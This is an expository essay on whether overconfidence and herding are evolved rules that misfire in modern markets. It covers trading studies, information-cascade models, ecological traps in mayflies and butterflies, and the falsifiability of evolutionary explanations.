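| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

As the theory predicts, participants overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and their rank relative to other participants on easy ones. Full feedback after every quiz did not steadily reduce either error. That isn't surprising if people were already making reasonable guesses about quizzes whose difficulty they couldn't know in advance.

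Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. On average, participants were 90.5% sure that a score lay within a given range, but they were right only 73.1% of the time. Moore and Healy say their theory does little to explain this. The statistical account also doesn't explain why the prospect of an interview would raise people's private estimates of their performance. It makes an evolutionary explanation unnecessary for many findings, but not all.

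### Investors who trade too much

Johnson and Fowler suggest that their model may help explain why overconfidence is still common even if it contributes to market bubbles and financial collapses. Overconfidence would be a misfire if a rule that once helped people win contests over food or territory now leads them to trade shares when they shouldn't.

The best-known evidence that investors trade too much comes from *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000), a study of 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while those that traded infrequently earned 18.5% and the market returned 17.9%. At these rates, $10,000 would grow in six years to about $19,100 for the most active traders and about $27,700 for the infrequent ones.

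The active investors chose shares almost as well as investors who rarely traded, earning similar returns before costs. But selling one share and buying another cost an average of 3% in commissions and 1% in the gap between buying and selling prices, and the most active households replaced their whole portfolio more than two and a half times a year. These costs were specific to the 1990s, so trading this often would lose investors less money at a broker with lower fees.

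Barber and Odean attribute the trading to overconfidence, but their account data do not measure it. In *Boys will be Boys* (2001), they instead compared men with women, because psychologists had found men to be more overconfident about finance. Among more than 35,000 households, men traded 45% more than women, and trading reduced men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. This fits the theory, but men may also trade more because they enjoy gambling more.

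In *Overconfidence and Trading Volume* (2007), Glaser and Weber sent a questionnaire measuring overconfidence to about 3,000 customers of an online broker and compared the answers of 215 of them with their trades. Customers who wrongly thought their past returns were above average traded more, as did those who thought their investment skills were above average. Overprecision was unrelated to trading, although most financial models assume it is the reason overconfident investors trade. These results support the misfire account, because the contest model explains overplacement but not overprecision.

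It is harder to say which difference between a contest and a stock market makes the rule fail. In the contest model, a weaker individual gains by overrating itself only if its rival backs down. A confident buyer of shares does not make a better-informed seller back down. The seller is happy to trade, and the buyer never sees who the seller is. Animals in the model are also harmed only when both claim the resource, whereas investors pay on every trade. The active households earned almost nothing extra before costs, so their *r* was close to zero and far below either threshold.

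If this explanation is right, overconfidence should do better in markets where a rival can see it and withdraw, such as a takeover battle in which a determined bidder scares off the others. Under the persuasion theory, by contrast, a fund manager who has to win over clients might profit from overconfidence even if it leads to bad trades, but a household trading alone through a discount broker has nobody to convince.

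Overtrading could also persist because of poor feedback, which Lo lists separately from a changed environment. Suppose an investor's return differs from the market's by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An investor who trails the market by an average of 6.5 points a year, as the most active households did, needs more than nine years of returns before the average loss is twice its standard error. The average household, which trailed by 1.5 points a year, would need almost 180 years. Such investors may never find out that they are not good at picking shares, though competition might still remove them from the market.

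### Where people underrate themselves

People often underrate themselves, but not clearly in the situations where the contest model predicts it. Moore and Healy describe a study in which students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on Amazon plants at 6% on average. New drivers think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better. Collins's *Overconfidence* reviews research on market entry in which too few people entered when the competition looked difficult, and people in hard markets ranked themselves too low relative to others.

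In these cases people underplace themselves because the task is hard, whereas the contest model predicts underconfidence when the losses from a fight far exceed the value of the prize. Moore and Healy paid participants according to their rank, with the same prizes for easy and hard quizzes and no penalty for competing. The statistical account predicts overplacement on the easy quizzes and underplacement on the hard ones, but the contest model gives no reason for the change.

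A quiz may not trigger the inherited rule because it isn't a confrontation, but then it would be odd for buying shares through a broker to trigger it. If people instead carried the same upward bias into every task, it should have appeared in Moore and Healy's medium quizzes, where neither surprising difficulty nor surprising ease could hide it. Participants overplaced themselves by only 0.04 points on those quizzes, and before each quiz they expected the same average score, 5.36, for themselves and the other participant.

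A general bias should also make the same people overconfident in different tasks. Sophia Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence in forecasting baseball, solving abstract puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how researchers measure it. These are early results from a conference poster, but they suggest that overprecision, which the contest model does not explain, is the kind of overconfidence most likely to be a stable trait.

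A more direct test would keep the task the same and change only the cost of a fight. Pairs of people could privately estimate their own ability, then compete for €2. If both claimed the prize, each would pay €1 in one version and €10 in the other. If people overrated themselves in the €1 version and underrated themselves in the €10 version, they would be adjusting to costs, as the model predicts they would evolve to do. It would then be harder to explain why they don't adjust to the cost of trading shares. A fixed rule from an earlier environment would produce the same overconfidence in both versions. According to the statistical account, an unexpectedly easy task could do the same, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a harder one.

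## Herding

People who herd rely too little on their own judgement, the opposite of overconfidence. Before researchers can show that herding is a misfire, they have to show that people are copying each other.

### Acting alike without copying

When it starts to rain, people on a street open their umbrellas without needing to copy one another. Investors may likewise sell on the same day because they have all read the same news.

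Natural selection can also produce uniform behaviour without imitation. If one action in Brennan and Lo's model suddenly becomes clearly better than the other, nearly everyone will choose it after enough generations. Brennan and Lo remark that individuals would appear to an outside observer to be coordinating and communicating, even though they aren't. They say that true herding requires more sophisticated adaptations, such as senses and behaviour that varies with circumstances. Their model therefore doesn't explain why people copy each other.

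Market crashes are hard to interpret for the same reason. Sornette's *Critical Market Crashes* reports that share prices fell by more than 20% in 19 of 23 major industrial countries in October 1987, and that researchers never found a clear cause. Some blamed computer programs that sold shares automatically, but markets without such programs crashed too. Sornette suspects that investors had been imitating one another for months beforehand. Imitation would explain why markets fell together, but so would a shared belief that shares had become too expensive.

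### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can end up ignoring what they know. Banerjee independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992).

Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, only one of which is good. Each person has a private signal, such as a friend's opinion, that is right 70% of the time. Each can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. If the evidence is evenly balanced, people follow their own signal.

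The first person follows her signal. If the second person's signal agrees with her choice, he joins her. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his signal. If the first two people choose the same restaurant, the third knows of two signals in its favour, so she goes there even if her own signal favours the other one. Her choice then reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person also has only the first two signals and his own to go on. He joins the crowd too, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people make the same choice whatever their private signals are.

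The first two people are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the third person starts afresh. The probability that the cascade settles on the wrong restaurant is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%.

Someone acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying roughly halves the risk of a mistake.

Pooling 100 people's signals and going with the majority could reduce the risk much more, to less than one error in 10,000. In Banerjee's example, 99 out of 100 people have signals favouring restaurant B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. Restaurant A also starts with a slightly better reputation, which is enough to break the tie between the first two people's signals. The second person therefore chooses A, and the other 98 follow. Banerjee calls the harm that copiers do to those behind them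 a herd externality, and shows that a group may do better if its first few members cannot see what anyone else has chosen.

Overconfidence can make wrong cascades less likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5% to 24.7%. People who slightly overrate their own signals would follow them instead, and the chance would fall back to 15.5%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey by the same three economists and Omer Tamuz, makes this point with a similar example. The overconfident person is no worse off, because both options looked equally good, and everyone later in the queue benefits.

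### When the right answer changes

Suppose a cascade has formed and the good restaurant loses its chef, so the other one becomes better. From then on, 70% of newcomers have a signal favouring the other restaurant. But if they believe the right answer never changes, they will still join the crowd, and nobody behind them will learn what their signals were. The change raises the share of cascades that are wrong from 15.5% to 84.5%, while someone who follows their own signal is still wrong only 30% of the time.

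This would be a clear misfire, since the same rule that halved the risk of error now almost triples it. But it depends on people not knowing that the answer can change. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, study people who do know. In their model, the right answer has a fixed probability *ε* of switching after each person's choice, so earlier choices become less informative as time passes. If signals are right with probability *a*, cascades on a single option form only when

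*ε* < *a*(1 − *a*).

With signals that are right 70% of the time, the limit is 21%. Above that, the world changes too quickly for anyone to ignore their own signal. Below it, cascades form but always end, and the maximum length is

log(1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*)) / log(1 − 2*ε*).

A cascade can last for at most about 27 people if the chance of a switch is 1% per person, and about 272 if the chance is 0.1%. After that, a newcomer's own signal is a better guide than the crowd.

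A cascade rests on so little information that suspecting a change can be enough to end it, and people can even abandon one too readily. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, signals are right 90% of the time and there is a 5% chance that the right answer changes after the hundredth person. The probability that the crowd switches is at least 9.35%, which is higher than the probability that the right answer changes.

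So the models predict a lasting failure only if people copy by a fixed rule or do not realise how changeable their surroundings have become.

### When too many people copy

In these models everyone receives a signal without any loss of payoff. *Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers, 1988) describes a population in which learning for oneself reduces the payoff. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1 and learning it takes away 0.3, so someone who learns alone always ends up with 0.7. A copier avoids this loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. In some generations the environment changes, and everything the previous generation knew becomes wrong.

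The first copiers imitate people who have learned for themselves, so they go wrong only when the environment has changed. Copying therefore does better than learning if the chance of a change is smaller than the penalty for learning, which in this example means below 30% per generation.

But as copying spreads, copiers increasingly imitate other copiers, whose behaviour may be several changes out of date. If a share *p* of the population copies and the chance of a change is *u*, the formula in *Does Culture Evolve?* implies that a copier is right with probability

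(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

With *u* at 10%, the first copiers are right 90% of the time. Copying then spreads until about 74% of people copy, when copiers are right only 70% of the time and do no better than learners. The population's average is then 0.7, the same as before anyone copied. If the environment changes in only 1% of generations, about 98% of people copy, and the average is still 0.7.

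A population that only copies can do even worse, because nobody learns independently and so there is no new information to copy. In simulations in *The forces at hand* (2026), such a population had an average fitness of 16.8, while populations that copied less averaged between 19.7 and 19.8.

Rogers's result complicates the claim that copying served our ancestors well. Selection could have spread copying simply because each copier gained at first, without making the population better off. But that seems hard to reconcile with human history. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that social learning is essential to explaining how humans came to live in a wider range of habitats than any other land species.

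People may have avoided Rogers's result by copying selectively. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes critical learners, who try out what they copied and learn for themselves if it fails. If everyone did this and testing carried no penalty, people would need to learn for themselves only in the 10% of generations when the environment had changed. The average would then rise from 0.7 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97.

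Slower feedback is one modern difference that could make copying fail. A forager who copies someone's choice of berries soon finds out whether they are edible, but a saver who copies a colleague's choice of pension fund may not learn for decades whether it was good. If so, the saver's mistake is a misfire caused by the delay, and prompt, clear results should correct it.

### Following the majority

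In the 1980s, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson proposed that people also have a more specific habit, which they called conformist transmission. It means adopting the most common behaviour at a rate higher than its share of the population.

Suppose 60% of people plant maize and the rest plant beans. If each newcomer copies one person at random, the share planting maize stays at 60%. If each newcomer looks at three people and copies the majority, the share rises to 64.8% in the next generation and to about 97% after five. Copying the majority can be a good way to learn. If 70% of people have found the better crop, a newcomer who copies one person at random chooses it 70% of the time, while one who copies the majority of three chooses it 78.4% of the time.

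The same habit makes a population slow to respond to change. If the climate shifts and 10% of farmers discover that another crop now grows better, only 2.8% of newcomers who copy the majority of three farmers will plant it. Conformists therefore help to eliminate the better crop, unless enough people learn for themselves or copy successful farmers instead.

Evidence that people inherited a tendency to copy the majority is thinner than the evidence that copying in general is ancient. Boyd and Richerson (1996) note that young rats come to prefer foods they have smelled on other rats' fur, but a rat can do that without counting how many others ate the food. In *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Henrich (2001) models how new products and practices spread. Adoption typically starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and in his models this pattern appears only when copying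 matters more than individual learning. But word of mouth would produce a similar curve even if nobody preferred to copy the majority.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In the 1990s, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model with students, who took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Before guessing, each student privately saw one ball, which pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time, and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made them possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. The theory predicts that 20% of cascades will be wrong if people follow their own signals when the evidence is balanced. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) finds that sequences of AI agents also end in cascades.

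People seem to copy others too little in such experiments, whereas a strong inherited urge to follow the crowd should make them copy too much. In 2010, the economist Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 experiments and found that when participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal, they usually did not. On average, they went against their own signal only when it was at least twice as likely to be wrong as right. This fits overconfidence in one's own information better than it fits a general herding bias.

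Finance professionals also copy others. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which traders followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals. But the traders judged how informative those choices were better than students did, so experience may refit the rule.

Simple cascade experiments also leave out market prices, which adjust as people trade. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, points out that one might expect prices to eliminate herding because they carry information themselves. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, and two people with favourable signals have bought it. To a third person with an unfavourable signal, it is worth 70 cents. She should buy if the price is still 50 cents, but sell if it has risen to 84.5 cents to reflect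 the first two purchases.

The effect of buying on prices is a good candidate for why an old copying rule would fail in markets. Investors who buy a share raise its price for those who follow them, which doesn't happen when foragers follow others to a patch of berries.

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested this with finance professionals in an experiment they published in 2009. When the price adjusted fully to earlier trades, so that herding never made sense, the professionals seldom herded. Some traded against the crowd. In a second version, traders could not be sure that anyone had new information, which sometimes made it rational to herd. They herded more, though less than the theory predicted.

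These results count against the idea that people carry a fixed rule into markets. The professionals copied more when copying made sense than when it didn't. However, they knew exactly how the experimental price worked, unlike investors in a real bubble.

### Funds and panics

Field studies of professional investors also find less herding than one might expect. In a 1992 study of 769 US pension funds, Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that if purchases and sales were equally common overall, about 52.7% of the funds trading a typical share would be on the same side, compared with 50% if they traded independently. In 1999, Russ Wermers reported slightly more herding among mutual funds, mostly in the shares of small companies. Over the next six months, the shares that funds bought in herds returned about 4 percentage points more than those they sold in herds. This suggests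 that the funds were often responding to the same good information, and doesn't indicate that following each other harmed them.

Herding may matter more in some markets. Chari and Kehoe argue that it accounts for a substantial part of the volatility of investment flows to emerging economies. But investors may pull money out of a country quickly either because they imitate each other or because they all fear the same default, and the size of the flow does not show which.

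Researchers can learn more about herding if they know who could observe whom. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda studied Irish immigrants with accounts at a New York savings bank during the panics of 1854 and 1857. They found that the main influence on depositors' behaviour in both panics was their social networks, which depended on where they came from in Ireland and where they lived in New York. A shock that affected everyone equally would not easily explain this. But friends may have passed on rumours about the bank rather than copied each other's withdrawals.

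The best evidence of harmful copying comes from outside finance. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of patients waiting for transplants, who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A refusal might mean that the kidney is bad, but it might also mean that it was unsuitable for that particular patient. The cascade model explains how such mistakes can occur even if the environment never changes.

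### Protecting a reputation

In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed an explanation of herding among managers that doesn't require an evolved rule. In their model, managers copy each other to convince their employers that they are good at their jobs. Some managers receive useful signals and others receive worthless ones, but nobody knows which managers are which. Good managers tend to see the same evidence, so agreeing with a colleague looks like a sign of ability.

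Suppose half of all managers are good. Good managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while the others might as well toss a coin. Two managers choose between the same two investments, and an employer who assumes that both followed their signals then judges the second manager. The employer should put the probability that this manager is good at:

| Second manager's choice | If it turns out right | If it turns out wrong |
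|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

The second manager looks better by agreeing, whether the choice succeeds or fails. A mistake that would nearly destroy the manager's reputation if made alone hardly harms it if the first manager made the same one. A manager who cares only about reputation will therefore copy the first even when private evidence favours the other investment. Banerjee points out that in his own model, by contrast, people receive the full benefit of their choices and have nobody to impress.

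Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found some support for this explanation in 2000. Among analysts who forecast companies' earnings, inexperienced ones were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making forecasts far from the consensus, even when they were equally accurate. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. They may have had less confidence in their own information, but that wouldn't explain why employers punished them for departing from the consensus.

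Reputation can't explain all herding, because bank depositors, kidney patients and students guessing urns for money have no employer to impress. But it is a strong alternative to Lo's hypothesis as an explanation of herding among professionals, the case most important to that hypothesis. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the same fund managers trade their own money in private and clients' money in public. If they copied others only in public, reputation would be the better explanation.

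If the managers also copied in private, they might still be learning sensibly from one another. To test this, the experimenters could give each manager a private signal that was right 70% of the time, then show them choices they knew had been made by tossing a coin. Anyone who followed the coin would be right only half the time and would impress nobody. Managers who followed it anyway would show the fixed copying habit that the misfire account depends on.

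## What changes make a useful rule fail, and how quickly rules adjust

If fund managers copied choices they knew to be random, they would be following a fixed habit. To show that the habit was a misfire, someone would also have to identify a change that made it harmful after it had been useful, and explain why the managers had not adjusted.

### Kinds of change

A rule uses something observable, such as a rustle in the grass, to guess something important, such as whether there is a snake. Machine-learning researchers write *x* for what a system observes and *y* for what it has to predict, and they classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change. These categories cover some, but not all, of the changes that can make a rule fail.

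| What changes | Example | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What a cue indicates | Harmless lizards arrive and rustle just as snakes do | Concept shift: the probability of *y* given *x* changes |
| How common the danger is | Snakes become rarer, but each one rustles as before | Label shift: the probability of *y* changes, but not that of *x* given *y* |
| The harm each mistake does | Snakes lose their venom | None, because *x* and *y* are as frequent as before |
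| Whether risks are shared | Bad days used to strike hunters separately and now strike them all together | Usually none, because each hunter's own odds stay the same |
| Which situations arise | The walker moves to a city | Covariate shift: the probability of *x* changes, but not that of *y* given *x* |

If snakes lost their venom, jumping at every rustle would become a bad policy, but a researcher who recorded only rustles and snakes would not notice the change.

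A change from independent to shared risk is just as easy to miss. Suppose 100 funds each have a 1% chance of having to sell everything in a given month. On average, one fund sells each month, whether or not the risks are related. But the chance that all 100 sell in the same month is practically zero if the risks are independent, and 1% if all the funds sell in response to the same signal.

A rule can cause the change that makes it fail by becoming popular. In his 2017 book, Lo recommends a fund that moves partly into cash when the stock market's volatility rises above a threshold, and borrows to buy more shares when volatility falls below it. The economist Goodhart (2018), in *Lo and Behold*, objects that volatility usually jumps when prices are falling. If many investors used the rule, they would all sell as prices fell, worsening both the fall and the volatility. He objects more generally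 that Lo treats the environment as something external that people adapt to, although people make the markets, laws and technology themselves.

A rule can fail in a new situation even though the relationship it is meant to describe has not changed. Between the ages of 5 and 10, children grow from about 110 cm to 140 cm, or 6 cm a year. A straight line through those heights fits well, but it predicts that a 40-year-old will be 3.2 metres tall.

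Many changes do no harm. A walker who hears twice as many rustles, each still with a 2% chance of being a venomous snake, should still jump at every one. The psychologist Stewart-Williams points out that modern life suits some of our evolved needs better than older environments did. For much of our evolutionary history, about half of all children died before they were five. The newness of stock markets is therefore no evidence that any particular rule fails in them.

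### Mayflies on asphalt

Biologists have seen some animals' rules for choosing a habitat fail after the environment changed. They call a habitat an ecological trap when animals choose it even though they would do better elsewhere. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, traps arise when rapid change breaks the link between the cues animals use and the quality of the habitat.

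Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads are one of the best-understood examples of a useful rule failing. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. In *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) suspected that mayflies find water by this light and that dark, smooth asphalt reflects it too. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those she lays on a road die.

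To test the idea, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on a road beside a creek near Budapest and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil, so shininess was not enough to attract them. In five counts of another species the next year, 241 landed on shiny black plastic and one on matt black cloth, so darkness was not enough either. The shiny black plastic, like the road, polarised light strongly.

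No mayflies mated or laid eggs above the paler and rougher patches of the same road. A pale, rough road changes the landscape as much as a dark, smooth one, but the mayflies' rule still works there because the road doesn't produce the cue. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports a similar result for a black surface with the texture of a rose petal. It hardly polarised light, and practically no mayflies landed on it.

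The mayfly example also shows that the type of shift depends on what the animal can observe. If mayflies can't tell asphalt from water, the same cue now means something different, which is concept shift. A person can tell a road from a river, so for them the road is a new situation.

### A trap that biologists predicted

*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (2018) describes a trap that the biologists Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan had foreseen for an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies on a Nevada ranch. The butterflies used to lay their eggs on blue-eyed Mary, a small native plant that often withered before the caterpillars had finished feeding. Cattle ranching brought in narrow-leaved plantain, a European weed that lives longer. Caterpillars survived better on it from the start, although they grew more slowly.

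In the 1980s, Singer and Parmesan's group found that the butterflies were evolving a preference for plantain. According to University of Texas at Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*, the group warned in 1993 that the ranch's management could change faster than the butterflies could evolve. By the mid-2000s, the butterflies used only plantain. The ranch removed its cattle in 2005, and tall grass then shaded the plantain, cooling it by about 7°C. The caterpillars need warmth, and by 2008 the population was extinct.

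The population could have survived if some of its members had still used blue-eyed Mary, a native plant that grew in drier places the grass did not affect. Similarly, in Brennan and colleagues' model, mutation slows a population's growth in stable times but can save it when conditions change.

In 2013 and 2014, other checkerspots recolonised the meadow, following the old rule of feeding only on blue-eyed Mary. The butterflies that followed the failed rule had died without adjusting it.

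### Values learned in pairs

Laboratory experiments can do the same for people, because researchers can create the earlier environment. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, asked 60 people to choose repeatedly between abstract symbols, which always appeared in the same pairs. Some pairs offered a chance to win €1 and others a chance to win 10 cents. In the rest, people tried to avoid losing one of those amounts. The better symbol in each pair won the money or avoided the loss 75% of the time, and the worse one did so 25% of the time.

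Participants then chose between symbols from different pairs, without seeing the results. The better symbol in the 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents a choice on average, and the worse symbol in the €1 pair was worth 25 cents. But people picked the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the choices that included it and the €1 symbol in only 41%. They also made this mistake when the two symbols appeared together, giving up an average of 17.5 cents. Similarly, they tended to prefer a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average to one that gained 2.5 cents, if the losing symbol had been the better one in its pair.

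Bavard and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn a mixture of relative and absolute values:

learned value = *ω* × relative value + (1 − *ω*) × absolute value.

On the relative scale, the better result in any pair counts as 1 and the worse result as 0. The better 10-cent symbol therefore has a relative value of 0.75 and an absolute value of €0.075. The worse €1 symbol scores 0.25 on both scales. The 10-cent symbol seems more valuable when

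0.75*ω* + 0.075(1 − *ω*) > 0.25,

which is true if *ω* is above about 0.26. So even someone who relies mostly on absolute values can get the choice wrong.

Relative values worked well while the pairs stayed together. The two 10-cent symbols differed by only 5 cents a choice and the two €1 symbols by 50 cents. A person who learned only absolute values should therefore have had much more trouble with the small prizes, but participants did only moderately worse with them. When the researchers recombined the symbols, each one still paid exactly as before, which makes this a case of covariate shift.

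*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports the same kind of error. Its 75 participants chose correctly only 40% of the time when the better symbol from a losing pair appeared with the worse symbol from a winning pair. In its model, people value an outcome by the money or points they receive plus an internal reward for achieving their goal.

A simpler explanation is that people tend to repeat past choices. Participants had chosen the better 10-cent symbol many times but had seldom chosen the worse €1 symbol, because a better one was always next to it. In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed earlier data from 350 others, including Bavard and colleagues' participants. A model that combined ordinary learning from rewards with a tendency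 to repeat past choices fitted the data better than every model of relative value they tested.

The failure is well established, but it is not clear which rule causes it. Researchers could find out by making people choose both symbols equally often during learning. The mistake should disappear if it comes from repetition, but not if it comes from relative values.

### How fast experience refits a rule

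Different parts of a rule can adjust at different speeds. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) describes checkerspots in California that moved to a new plant after loggers cleared parts of a forest. Between 1984 and 1989, the butterflies evolved to accept the new plant more readily. But in 1991 they still laid their eggs about 0.6 cm above the ground, as they had on their old plant, even though the new plant's leaves are less nutritious at that height. Populations with a long history on similar plants lay their eggs about 5 cm up.

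Selection may also fail to change a rule in the time available. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) bred spider mites for ten generations under different selection regimes. The mites still chose cucumber over tomato, even though cucumber had become the worse choice for them.

Learning is often faster, but it requires more than one attempt. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that animals can't learn to avoid a trap they meet only once in their lives. People make some decisions almost as rarely. A worker who chooses a pension fund at 25 and learns at 65 that it was a bad choice has no chance to apply the lesson.

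People get more practice with the stock market, but they seem to learn from it slowly. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2009) compared US households that had lived through different stock market returns. The final version, based on surveys from 1960 to 2007, finds that people who had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns. Those who did own shares put less of their money into them. Recent returns mattered most, but returns from early in life still had some influence decades later.

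If the weight people give to each year's return falls in a straight line from last year back to the year they were born, the last ten years make up 56% of the total weight for a 30-year-old but only 31% for a 60-year-old. A bad decade will therefore discourage young people more than older people. Malmendier and Nagel found this pattern: few young households owned shares in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, but many did in the late 1990s, after years of rising prices.

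This is good evidence that people fit their rules to the markets they have lived through. Old and young investors in 1982 faced the same market and could look up the same history, and the comparison accounts for differences in age, year and household characteristics. It is weaker evidence that these rules fail, because a person who avoids shares after a bad decade makes a mistake only if future returns are better than that decade suggests, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand. Goodhart similarly argues that economic forecasts go badly wrong when the structure of the economy changes, because it is hard to tell quickly whether a shock is temporary.

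Frequent trading can refit a rule more thoroughly. In a 2004 study, the economist John List repeated the experiment with mugs and chocolate bars among people at a sports-card market. Only those who made eleven or more trades a month showed less of an endowment effect. Their experience came from trading cards, not mugs, so they seem to have learned about giving things up in general rather than about the prices of particular goods.

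People who aren't attached to their possessions might also be more likely to become traders. To address this, List's 2011 experiment assigned trading experience at random, and the experience again weakened the endowment effect. Among the Hadza, by contrast, the effect was stronger where people had more contact with markets. A little trade may therefore affect people quite differently from a hundred trades a year. Most people sell a house only a few times in their lives, so they are unlikely to get enough practice to lose their attachment to it.

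### Whether competition removes biased traders

Even if biased traders never learn, they might lose their money to better ones, but this can be very slow. At the returns Barber and Odean reported, and without new savings, the most active households would take about 12 years to lose half of their share of the market's wealth and about 41 years to lose nine-tenths. The average household would take 54 years to lose half. Most would retire first, and new investors with the same bias could take their place.

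Some biased traders may even gain on accurate ones. Suppose shares return 6% a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who keeps a fraction *f* of their wealth in shares can expect it to grow faster than cash by roughly

0.06*f* − 0.02*f*²

a year in the long run. The subtracted term is there because wealth grows by multiplication, as populations do in Brennan and Lo's model, so variation slows it down. Now take three investors who dislike risk equally and buy shares in proportion to the extra return they expect.

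| Extra return expected from shares | Fraction of wealth in shares | Long-run growth above cash |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (accurate) | 50% | 2.5% a year |
| 12% | 100% | 4.0% a year |
| 36% | 300%, mostly borrowed | 0% a year |

The moderate optimist's wealth doubles relative to the accurate investor's in about 46 years, while the extreme optimist falls behind. The investors who do best are those closest to the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest, here 150%, and an accurate but cautious investor may be further from it than an overconfident one. The accurate investor has not made a mistake, since they may prefer a lower but safer return.

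In 2001, David Hirshleifer and Guo Ying Luo described another advantage of overconfidence. In their model, some people trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value and push its price away from that value. Overconfident traders exploit these pricing errors more aggressively than rational traders do, and earn enough to remain a substantial part of the population indefinitely.

In a 2006 model by Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield, irrational traders can still affect prices after their share of total wealth has become negligible. This is because they bet heavily on extreme outcomes, and today's price partly reflects what shares would be worth in those outcomes.

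These results come from models, not real markets. But they weaken an argument that both critics and supporters of Lo might use, that a bias still common among traders must be either useful to them or too recent for competition to have removed. The bias could also be old and harmful, with competition removing it too slowly for it to disappear. And a bias that makes traders richer has not misfired financially, even if it harms them in other ways.

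### Stories fitted after the fact

So many changes and speeds of adjustment are possible that a theorist could explain almost any behaviour as a rule from some earlier environment. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. In 1979, he and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists accepted adaptive explanations because they were plausible, while neglecting equally plausible alternatives. They said they would object less strongly if the approach could, even in principle, lead biologists to reject an adaptive explanation for lack of evidence.

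In 2026, Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues replied in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* that researchers have rejected several evolutionary psychology hypotheses. They wrote that for a hypothesis to be falsifiable, its predictions must be concrete enough for obtainable evidence to contradict them, and must follow from the hypothesis, so that if the predictions are false, the hypothesis is too.

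One of their examples is the hypothesis that women evolved to seek good genes from short-term partners, and therefore prefer more masculine men on the fertile days of their cycle. Early studies supported this, but two later ones did not. A study of 584 women found no link between hormonally assessed fertility and preference for masculine faces, and a study that used urine tests to detect ovulation in 157 women found no shift towards masculine traits. Some of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis now say the early claims were too bold. The other two examples are the ideas that men evolved to commit rape when they lack partners, and that genes for male homosexuality survive because gay men help their relatives raise more children.

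Costello and colleagues have shown that individual hypotheses can fail, but they concede that their general framework is designed to survive such failures. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists protect a theory's core by revising the assumptions around it. For example, evolutionary psychologists once predicted that rumours of promiscuity would always make a rival less attractive. When this turned out to be wrong, they limited the prediction to people looking for long-term partners. That is reasonable if new data support the narrower prediction, but it also means that no single result will refute the whole theory.

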